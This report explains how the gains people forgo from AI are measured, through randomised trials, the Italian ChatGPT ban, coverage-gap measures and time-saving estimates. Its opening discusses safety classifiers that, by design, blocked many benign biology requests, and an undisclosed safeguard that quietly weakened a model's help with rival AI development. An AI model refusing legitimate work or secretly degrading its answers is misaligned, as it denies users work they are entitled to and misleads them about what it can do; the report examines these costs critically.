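Anthropic doesn't dispute that it blocks many harmless requests. It describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the classifiers trigger on requests that it knows are likely benign, and says it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, Anthropic measured about 85% fewer biology-related switches than at launch in its own testing. Ordinary questions about lab results and symptoms account for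 much of the improvement.

Fable still hands over work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic classes as dual-use because the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic considers a block on a vaccine researcher to be the classifier working as intended, but the researcher would call it a wrongly refused request, so a published error rate would depend on which of them had labelled the data. Newer models have the same arrangement. Anthropic says on its help page for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 that most requests do not encounter these interventions, but it gives no rate.

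The August update is also a better baseline than Mythos for measuring the loss. Anthropic was unwilling to offer the public Mythos's biological abilities, but a more precise classifier proved feasible within two months. The gain forgone because of the launch safeguards is therefore the difference between the old classifier and the new one over those two months. Anthropic argues that waiting for the better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Compared with that delay, the early launch benefited everyone except biologists, who lost little.

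### Users who adapt and attacks that never happen

A benchmark runs a fixed list of tasks, but a real user whose question triggers a classifier may reword it, take it to a competitor's model or give up. Rewording and switching make the true loss smaller than the benchmark estimate. Giving up can make it larger, because the questions a biologist stops asking after two refusals are not counted as blocked requests. Other people never ask at all, which is part of the capability overhang, the gap between what AI tools can do and what people use them for.

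Users can't adapt to a loss they can't see. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the first version of a Fable safeguard, with which Anthropic made the model less effective at helping to develop rival AI models, without telling users. An outside tester would have recorded the weaker answers as the model's real ability. Anthropic soon replaced this safeguard with a visible switch to an Opus model.

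Benchmarks also contain no attackers. A safeguard that stops a hundred attacks a day gets the same score as one that stops none if both interrupt the same test tasks, so every difference between Mythos and Fable appears as a loss. The biological evidence in the system card shows how much benchmarks miss by leaving out attackers. Anthropic had six two-person teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in language models, use Mythos 5 to plan the defence of a crop against an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outperformed all three teams with a specialist. The teams had 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Nobody ran the exercise without the model to test that estimate, and six teams is a small sample.

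If the estimate is roughly right, it measures what Fable's launch classifier could have withheld from a legitimate researcher. It also suggests the time savings the classifier could have denied someone planning to spread such a disease. To weigh that harm against that benefit, an analyst would need to know how many people of each kind the classifier blocked, but a record of triggers does not include their intentions.

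## Trials and bans that take AI away

Repeated trials work less well for people than for AI models, so researchers measure what people gain from AI by comparing people who have it with people who don't, or tasks done with and without it. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people or tasks to the two groups at random. When a government bans a tool, the people who lose access form one group, and analysts look for the other in countries where people kept access.

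### How a randomised trial supplies the baseline

Suppose researchers toss a coin for each volunteer and give an AI tool to those who get heads. Any difference in skill or motivation between the two groups is then due to chance, and it tends to shrink as the groups grow. The average result of the group without the tool therefore estimates what the other group would have achieved without it. The difference between the two averages estimates the average realised gain, R, for the people who had the tool. It also estimates the average forgone gain, F, for those who didn't, with access to this tool as the feasible alternative.

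Such a trial cannot measure what a better tool or better habits would have added, because nobody in it had them. In the invented hospital, it would measure the 3 extra cancers detected with AI but not the 5 further detections forgone. Measuring those would require a third group of better-trained doctors.

### METR's 2025 trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers working on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The 246 completed tasks took two hours on average. When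 developers were allowed to use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Because the coin toss applied to tasks, every developer worked under both conditions, and differences in skill between developers mattered less. Fixing the tasks before the toss also avoided a weakness of earlier studies, which had counted lines of code or finished changes. A developer with AI may write longer code for the same function or split one change into several, and so raise those counts without getting more done. Becker and colleagues measured the percentage change in time instead:

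$$S=\frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI disallowed}]}-1$$

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers corrected for this. Even with 246 tasks, chance differences in difficulty can shift the estimate this much.

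The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had done so by 20%. Outside experts did worse. Economists predicted an average reduction of 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%. The developers' error was specific to the effect of AI, as they were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it.

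Becker and colleagues looked for causes in screen recordings, surveys and interviews. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. They also knew their projects very well, so an assistant had less to add. The researchers warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

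In this setting, the realised gain was negative, so developers lost no time by working without AI. Those allowed to use AI lost time through the way they used it. They could have left it off, so their best feasible use was at least as fast as working without it. If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, the forgone gain is at least 19 minutes. This assumes that developers wanted only speed, but some said that working with AI took less effort.

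### Developers who won't work without AI

The models in that trial are now old. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it considers these data an unreliable guide to the size of the effect because developers had become reluctant to work without AI.

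Some developers declined to take part. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that take equally long by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30, so the average saving is 22%. If the developer withholds half of those 30 tasks, a trial of the remaining 85 would show a saving of 17%. If the developer withholds all 30, it would show 10%. The tasks in the trial are still assigned at random, so the estimate is right for them, but they no longer represent the developer's work.

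Dropping tasks after the coin toss biases the estimate more. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If the abandoned tasks are the ones that would have taken longest by hand, the remaining ones understate how long work takes without AI, and AI seems to save less time than it does.

METR therefore regards its estimate as a likely lower bound. This conclusion depends on developers knowing roughly which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do. If they withhold tasks because working by hand has become unpleasant, AI may save only a typical amount of time on those tasks, and the bias would be small. Withholding tasks would make the estimate too high only if developers withheld the ones on which AI helps them least, which is hard to believe.

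Attachment to AI was only part of the reason for the reluctance, since METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Time spent on tasks also became harder to measure because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was busy. METR judges that selection affects a minority of developers and tasks, so a smaller comparison group remains. However, the missing developers are probably the heaviest users of AI, who might lose the most without it.

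METR is considering several new designs. More people might accept the no-AI condition if experiments were shorter and more intensive, perhaps with higher pay. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks, but would be less realistic than letting them choose their own work. Assigning each developer, rather than each task, to the AI or no-AI condition would also reduce selection bias in the tasks, but more people might then refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise.

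The amount people would pay to keep access to AI is some evidence of its value. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much they would give up to keep AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the salaries, some answers exceeded a respondent's whole estimated wage, and employers may receive most of the benefit. METR suggests repeating the question with a real chance that respondents lose access for a month. This lottery could also create a randomised no-AI group if respondents were compensated enough to stay in it.

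### Saving time and producing more value

A trial that measures time correctly may still misstate the forgone gain, because people with AI choose different work. In a note on productivity estimates, METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift, meaning the factor by which AI improves something. Under simplifying assumptions, they rank as follows:

$$\text{uplift on old tasks}\le\text{uplift in value}\le\text{uplift on new tasks}$$

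Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week. Before AI, she fixes 36 bugs at an hour each and builds one data dashboard in four hours. AI doesn't help with the bugs but cuts a dashboard to 24 minutes. Her old week's work now takes 36.4 hours, an uplift of 1.1. But because dashboards now take so little time, she fixes 30 bugs and builds 25 dashboards in the same 40 hours. Without AI, that work would take 130 hours, an uplift of 3.25. The increase in the value of her output is somewhere between the two figures. The second is too high because she would never have spent 100 hours on dashboards.

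The middle quantity is what a programmer without AI forgoes. METR thinks its two trials may measure something between the uplifts on old and new tasks, because AI was already changing what developers did when they chose their tasks. METR's survey shows a similar difference between speed and value. The median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast, but the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

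These are self-reports, and METR gives reasons to doubt them. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew of the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

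Researchers can also estimate time savings without a comparison group, by taking a record of AI-assisted work and estimating how long the same work would have taken by hand. METR (2026) explored this with transcripts of programmers using coding agents, and used a language model to estimate the times. The transcripts include optional extras that nobody would have built by hand, and leave out everything people do without AI. A tenfold time saving in the transcripts therefore doesn't mean people produce ten times as much value.

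### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Keeping people away from AI is easier when they have not yet built their work around it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to test whether language models help novices learn the skills for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. These skills are dual-use, so helping users learn them may make everyone else less safe.

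The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training but no laboratory instruction, and had to work out which materials they needed. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The trial therefore measures only what AI adds for a person who already has Google and YouTube.

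The preregistered primary endpoint was completing three tasks: growing cells, cloning DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

This result leaves open whether AI raised the success rate, lowered it or made no difference, because the interval includes both AI cutting the rate by three quarters and AI multiplying it by 2.6. There were so few successes that two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would fail to detect a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, more often than not. A null result is evidence against only the effects that its interval excludes, which here include a tripling but not a doubling. Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models did not "substantially"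 increase completion, which is stronger than the primary result supports if a doubling counts as substantial.

A Bayesian analysis designed after the trial combined the results of all five tasks (the three core tasks plus pipette handling and RNA measurement) while allowing for differences between tasks and between participants. It found that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Given the model and the data, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. For the three core tasks, which made up the primary endpoint, the estimated ratio was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). These estimates depend on assuming that results on one task are informative about the others, and researchers have more freedom when they choose a model after a trial than when they register it beforehand.

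Participants with AI also made more partial progress, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance. It became significant (79.7% against 62.5%) when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions, but attendance came after random assignment, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

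The novices may also have missed part of the potential gain. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and novices struggled to get accurate answers. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial tested novices who had four hours of training in using mid-2025 models, so more skilled users or newer models could do better.

### How difference-in-differences works

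On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Access returned four weeks later. The ban was sudden and unrelated to how well Italian programmers were working, so economists could compare them with programmers in nearby countries, although the ban was not randomized. The comparison used public records from GitHub, where developers store and share code.

The method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that lost access with the change in a group that kept it. Here it is with invented numbers for the average developer's weekly contributions:

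| | Before the ban | During the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| France | 9 | 8 | −1 |

Contributions in Italy fell from 10 to 8. Attributing the whole drop to the ban would overstate its effect, since French developers also made one fewer contribution, perhaps because of Easter. Subtracting the French change leaves −2 − (−1) = −1 as the effect of the ban. Equivalently, the counterfactual baseline for Italy is 10 − 1 = 9 contributions, and the gain forgone through the ban is 9 − 8 = 1.

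With thousands of users and many days, researchers estimate the same quantity by regression. In its basic form, the equation for the output Y of user i on day t is

$$Y_{it}=\alpha_i+\lambda_t+\beta D_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

The term αᵢ is the user's normal level of output, and λₜ is whatever affects everyone on that day. D is 1 for Italians during the ban and 0 otherwise, and ε is the remaining random variation. The coefficient β is then the effect of the ban.

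The estimate depends on parallel trends, the assumption that without the ban Italian output would have changed in step with French output. No one can observe whether this is true, but researchers can check whether output in the two countries moved together before the ban. They can also rerun the analysis as if the ban had begun earlier, which should show no effect.

Two groups can move "in step" by changing by the same amount or by the same percentage. In the example, France lost one contribution, which is 11% of its output. If Italy would also have lost 11% without the ban, its baseline is 8.9 rather than 9, and the ban reduced output by 10% instead of 11%. The difference is small here, but it grows when the two groups start at very different levels.

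### Three estimates of the Italian ban

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) gave the first estimate within three weeks of the ban. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It found no significant change in overall output, and less experienced developers did more and better work during the ban. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) then found that productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban, with the largest losses among novices.

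| Study | Users | Comparison countries | Main outcome | Time after the ban | Change in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | over 8,000 | Austria, France | Whether a user published a software release that day | 2 working days | −50% among users with an employer or other affiliation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Whether a user produced any output that day | 4 working days | None clear overall; up 8% to 9% for newer accounts |
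| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Weekly number of new projects, code changes and proposals | 4 weeks | −6.4% overall; −15.2% for the newest quarter of accounts |

The 50% figure is the easiest to explain, because it describes the share of users who published a release rather than their total output. A release is a packaged version of a program that others can download. On an average day, only 2.4% of the affiliated users published one. During the first two working days of the ban, this share fell by 1.2 percentage points, or half, relative to the comparison countries. The published standard error implies an interval from about 0.2 to 2.2 points, or roughly a tenth to nine tenths of the average share. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures in two groups of users, and of the eight effects, only this one was significant. The number of code changes did not fall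 significantly.

The later two studies are harder to reconcile. Bonabi and colleagues criticise the earlier work because four days might miss effects that a four-week ban would show. But they found a fall of 7.9% in the first week, which includes the same four days, so the length of the period can't account for the whole disagreement.

The studies also measure different outcomes. A developer who makes 10 code changes a day instead of 20 has halved her output in the 2025 study, but shows no change if the analyst records only whether she was active. Kreitmeir and Raschky also checked their 2024 results with counts, though, and found a similar pattern. The remaining difference is in the people compared. Bonabi and colleagues matched Italian users with similar users in France and Portugal, while Kreitmeir and Raschky compared all the users in their sample. The 2024 paper counts everyone who joined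 GitHub in 2017 or later as less experienced, about half the sample, whereas the 2025 paper's novices are the newest quarter. Both use account age as a stand-in for skill, though a veteran programmer can open a new account.

The two studies imply that ChatGPT had opposite effects on novices. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that it hindered them, either by giving them faulty code that they couldn't easily detect or by distracting them. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that novices relied on it and lacked the expertise to manage without it. Either explanation could be true in some settings, but neither study observed how anyone used ChatGPT.

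The 6.4% estimate comes from a longer period and a more natural measure of output, but its check for parallel trends is weaker than it appears. Bonabi and colleagues report no significant differences between Italy and the comparison countries before the ban, but as in the laboratory trial, a lack of significance doesn't show that there was no difference. In the first two weeks of the pre-ban period, Italian output was 6.0% and 6.6% higher than predicted from the comparison countries, about the size of the estimated effect of the ban. In the other pre-ban weeks, the difference was 3% or less.

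Bonabi and colleagues describe the 6.4% fall as an equal gain from access, but reversing it takes a 6.8% gain. They also credit access with a 9.6% rise in knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, from the weeks before the ban to the weeks after it. Italians could use ChatGPT in both periods, and knowledge sharing did not fall significantly during the ban, so access alone can't explain the rise.

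### Ways round the ban

Italians could get round the ban on ChatGPT with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in searches for VPNs and in the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. If many people kept access in these ways, the measured effect of the ban is smaller than the effect of losing the tool. Bonabi and colleagues got similar estimates for the full period and for the first week alone, before they expected many people to have found a workaround.

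Workarounds can also inflate the estimate. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) thought that the brief fall in releases probably came from the time people spent getting round the ban. A sudden ban does cause people to lose that time, but the loss doesn't reflect a benefit that ChatGPT had been providing, because a country that had never had ChatGPT would not have lost it.

People in Italy could have switched to other AI tools during the ChatGPT ban, but the papers disagree about which were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible there. Bonabi and colleagues say that Bard reached Europe only in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. Both papers agree that developers could use GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code. Bonabi and colleagues found a fall of 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and 8.5% in projects in other languages.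 Some people switching to Copilot could explain the gap, but both estimates are too uncertain to tell. If people did switch, the ban's estimated effect is only what ChatGPT added to Copilot, which is less than the gain from AI as a whole.

### What happened to Italian share prices

Estimates based on investors' reactions are much larger. Washington University in St. Louis describes a working paper by accounting professor Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, who compared Italian companies with similar European ones during the ban. Companies in industries most exposed to generative AI returned 8.7% less than their European counterparts. Among Italian firms, small and new companies did about 7% worse than larger and older ones. The gap between buyers' offers and sellers' asking prices also widened, which the researchers attribute to small investors losing a tool for analysing companies.

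A share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, so the 8.7% fall is better evidence of what investors feared than of the output lost in April 2023. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, one month's profit is about 0.6% of its value, so even a month with no profit would explain only a small part of the fall. Investors may have expected a longer ban or stricter AI rules in Italy later. Something else that happened only in Italy may also have hurt these companies that month, and a comparison with European stocks can't rule that out.

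### Suspensions and outages

The Italian estimates concern a chatbot from early 2023, and they can't show what people lost in later interruptions, such as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 or an ordinary service outage. An analyst could apply the same method to those events, but a comparison group would be harder to find. If a provider loses service everywhere at once, no neighbouring country keeps access. The nearest substitute is people who use a competitor's model, but they may do different work, and their service may slow down as people who lost access switch to it.

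A programmer who loses AI for three hours may do other work and catch up later, so an analyst who counts only that day's output would overstate the loss. If services fail most often when demand is high, users are also unusually busy just before an outage, so comparing their output before and during it would exaggerate the effect.

Even a clean estimate from an interruption would measure only the loss to people who had arranged their work around AI. One developer in METR's second trial compared going back to working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Someone who had never had the tool might forgo much less, or much more if it would have let them do new kinds of work.

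## Comparing what AI could do with how it is used

Trials and bans show what people lose when they have to work without AI. They show less about work that people could use AI for but don't. To estimate this unused potential, analysts list the tasks that AI could speed up and check which appear in records of actual use. The tasks that don't appear make up the coverage gap, which is one way to measure the capability overhang. The gap is an amount of work, so an analyst must still estimate what the extra use would have been worth before calling it a forgone gain.

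### How usage records become a coverage gap

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a measure it calls observed exposure. It starts from O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in about 800 occupations. A 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues gave each task a rating, β. The rating is 1 if a language model alone could make the task at least twice as fast, 0.5 if it would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

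Anthropic then looks for each feasible task in its records of how people use Claude at work. A task that appears often enough counts as covered. It gets full weight if Claude does the task automatically and half weight if Claude works on it together with a person. In simplified form, with w for the share of working time that a task takes and c for its weight,

$$\text{theoretical coverage}=\sum_j w_j\beta_j,\qquad \text{observed coverage}=\sum_j w_j c_j$$

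Here is the calculation for an invented payroll clerk:

| Task | Share of time | β | Use of Claude | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering timesheets | 30% | 1 | Automated | 1 |
| Answering questions about pay | 40% | 1 | Together with the clerk | 0.5 |
| Checking tax rules | 20% | 1 | None | 0 |
| Meeting new staff | 10% | 0 | None | 0 |

Theoretical coverage is 90% and observed coverage is 30% + 20% = 50%, so the gap is 40 points. Only half of that gap, from the tax rules, is unused potential in the ordinary sense. The other 20 points arise because pay questions count at half weight, even though the clerk already uses Claude for them.

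For computer and mathematical occupations, Anthropic reports theoretical coverage of 94% and observed coverage of 33%, a gap of 61 points. Coverage reaches 75% for computer programmers, while 30% of US workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have jobs with no coverage.

Counting collaborative use at half weight could account for much of the 61-point gap. If Claude helped with every computer and mathematical task but never did one alone, observed coverage would be 50%, leaving a gap of 44 points. Anthropic classified 52% of conversations on its Claude.ai app in November 2025 as collaborative and 45% as automated. The collaborative share had risen by five points since its previous report, perhaps because of new product features. A shift like this lowers observed exposure even if people are getting more from Claude. Anthropic designed the measure to predict which jobs AI might displace, so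 automation deserves extra weight, but collaboration isn't necessarily worth half as much to the user.

### Who rated the tasks, and whose use counts

Eloundou and colleagues took their ratings from human annotators and GPT-4, not from people working in each occupation. The ratings also describe the language models of early 2023. Today's models can probably speed up some tasks that were rated 0 then, so the theoretical figure may be too low.

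It may also be too high, because a technically feasible task can still be impractical. For example, authorising drug refills for pharmacies has a β of 1, and Anthropic agrees that a language model could speed this up, but it has never seen Claude do it. Legal limits, missing software and the need for human review can all keep a task from appearing in usage records. In epidemiologists' terms for risk factors, 94% is closer to a theoretical optimum than to a level of use that some workplace has achieved.

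Anthropic found that 97% of the tasks it observed in use were rated 0.5 or 1. This is good evidence that people seldom use Claude for tasks rated infeasible. It doesn't test whether some tasks with high ratings are ones AI can't usefully do, and ratings that are too high would inflate the gap.

Anthropic's records cover only its own products. If a programmer writes tests with GitHub Copilot or an accountant drafts letters with ChatGPT, the task is missing from the data and can count as unused potential. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by looking for AI in the finished work. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million code changes by 170,000 GitHub developers, and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US. Their method can detect code from any company's model, but it only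 works where the output is public and the classifier can tell whether AI wrote it.

Observed coverage can also overstate use. A task counts as covered once enough people use Claude for it, even if most workers in the occupation still do it by hand. The 75% for programmers therefore doesn't mean they use Claude for three quarters of their work.

### OpenAI's comparison of heavy and typical users

An analyst can also compare typical users with the heaviest users instead of rating tasks. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. To estimate it, OpenAI counted the reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working through a problem, used by ChatGPT Plus subscribers. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. The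 average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the typical subscriber.

OpenAI also compared more than 70 countries. Subscribers in the leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens per person as those in the lagging ones, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. Users in Singapore sent more than three times as many coding messages per person as users in a typical country.

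The ratio of seven doesn't depend on what AI can do. If OpenAI released a much better model and everyone's use stayed the same, the overhang as OpenAI defines it would grow, but the ratio would still be seven. The ratio would also stay at seven if everyone doubled their use. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the comparison is an imperfect proxy because it doesn't measure the most the tools can do.

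Reasoning tokens are a sign of difficult work, but they also use compute. The settings that almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 also cut its output tokens to about a sixth, so counting tokens would make the worse settings look like deeper use of AI.

Heavy users may also have different needs from other users. Someone who wants recipes will ask easier questions than a mathematician who subscribes to Plus, but forgoes nothing by not asking for proofs. OpenAI reports that 19% of active ChatGPT Enterprise users have never used the data analysis tool. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that some of them may have no data to analyse, and that OpenAI can't see how much each country uses other companies' models.

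OpenAI also notes that subscribers in poorer countries may be unusually intensive users, because the $20 monthly price of Plus is a larger share of income there. Pakistan's high average may therefore reflect who is willing to pay for Plus more than how well the country as a whole uses AI.

### Does heavier use make people more productive?

Osborne (2026) wrote in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that the differences between countries "already translate into real productivity gains", but the report's evidence is weaker than that claim. In a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. People with more work suited to AI would report both using more advanced features and saving more time, even if the features themselves added little. heise online concludes that OpenAI's figures can't establish an effect on productivity,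 let alone on a national economy.

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang differently, as the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it. This definition is closer to a forgone gain, but OpenAI's evidence for the gap is the same sevenfold ratio, which measures use rather than value.

In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans doubts that users are at fault. He argues that if people can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT on an average day, talk of a capability gap may be a way to avoid admitting weak product-market fit. Demand may be low because the product doesn't meet enough of people's needs. OpenAI compares typical use with better use of the same product, while his objection implies a comparison with a better product. People may be forgoing a gain in both cases, but training them to use ChatGPT would help only in the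 first.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the answer, since it earns money when people use its models more. Its report also promotes OpenAI for Countries, the programme Osborne runs to form partnerships with governments. Its argument is still plausible. OpenAI points out that the largest gains from earlier general-purpose technologies, such as steam engines, came from everyday use at scale and not from invention alone. It also considers its estimate conservative, because the estimate leaves out subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan and everyone who uses the models through the API.

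Independent evidence from Denmark gives OpenAI's view some support. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a survey of workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had tried one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and offered training, the figures were 93% and 28%. The comparison adjusts for occupation, age, gender and experience, but employers may have promoted chatbots where they expected them to be useful. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that many people use AI less than they would with their employer's support.

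### Asking a model how long the work would have taken

To put a value on use, an analyst needs to know how much time it saves. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) describes an attempt to get this from the conversations themselves. Claude read 100,000 of them and estimated how many hours a competent professional would have needed without AI, and how many minutes the user spent with it. The estimated saving is

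$$1-\frac{\text{time with AI}}{\text{time without AI}}$$

The tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average, and Claude estimated that AI cut this by 80%. Savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

Both times are estimates, and Anthropic ran two checks on the time without AI. In the first, the researchers reworded the question, and Claude's answers changed little, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions. This shows that the answers are consistent, but they could still be wrong. The second check used 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. The rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44 for Claude's estimates and 0.50 for the developers' own, a respectable result given that Claude had seen only a title and a description of each task. Claude was further behind when the correlation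 was calculated on the logarithms of the times (0.46 against 0.67).

A correlation can't show whether the estimates are too high overall. If a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 20 with AI, the saving is 67%. If Claude doubled every estimate of the time by hand, its estimate for this task would rise to 120 minutes and the saving to 83%, but the correlation with actual times would stay the same. Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate times, especially for short tasks, but to underestimate them for long ones.

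Nobody timed the work done with AI. Claude has no record of what users do after a conversation ends, such as correcting its answer or starting again, so the true savings are probably smaller. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings (56%, 40%, 26% and 14%) and sometimes a loss.

Anthropic also used the estimates to calculate that if the whole US economy adopted current models over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year, roughly doubling its recent growth rate. The calculation weights the saving on each task by the time workers spend on it and by their share of the national wage bill, and it assumes no gain for tasks missing from the data. Anthropic presents the result as an exercise, not a forecast. A few months later it looked at how often Claude succeeds at its tasks, and this roughly halved the estimate, according to The Decoder's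 *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Complex tasks offered the largest savings, but Claude also failed at them more often.

### From more code to released software

Even a correct estimate of time saved on a task can overstate the gain in finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through the stages of making software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer who never did, and used the second developer's output from exactly one year earlier, when hidden use of AI was less likely. The table shows the change in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Supervised agents" edit code while the developer watches, and "autonomous agents" finish a task alone and submit it for review.

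| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228.2% | 741.3% | 658.3% | 1,627.8% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 35.9% | 109.1% | 33.6% | 178.6% |
| Projects worked on | 13.6% | 25.5% | 13.8% | 52.9% |
| Releases | 10.2% | 20.3% | not applicable | 30.5% |

Commits rose by about 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by weak links: people still have to review, combine and test the code, and more code doesn't give them more time to do it. In their model, if output at one stage grows by a factor G, output at the next stage grows by

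$$G_{\text{next}}=\left[\theta G^{\rho}+(1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

when human effort there stays fixed. θ is how strongly the next stage responds to a small increase in what it receives, and σ is how easily extra input can replace human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Twice as much code then gives 43% more output at the next stage. Ten times as much gives 59%, and even an unlimited amount would give no more than that. Agents can exceed this limit because they also help with later stages.

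Some of the drop between commits and releases may come from comparing different people. The estimates are percentages of each developer's earlier output, so the release figure leaves out anyone who had published no releases in the weeks before adoption. For GitHub's autonomous agent, the commit analysis included 57,377 adopters and the release analysis included 7,335. Developers who publish releases are probably more active than average, and supervised agents raised commits less among active developers (62% in the most active quarter, 217% in the least active). But Demirer and colleagues found the same drop from commits to releases across levels of earlier activity, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

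Developers may also have adopted AI just before a busy period. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A GitHub Pro subscription had no lasting effect, but adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a 23% rise in commits. Docker itself may have caused some of that rise, so 23% is an upper estimate of the bias. That is small next to 180% but close to the 30% for releases, although the 23% measures commits rather than releases.

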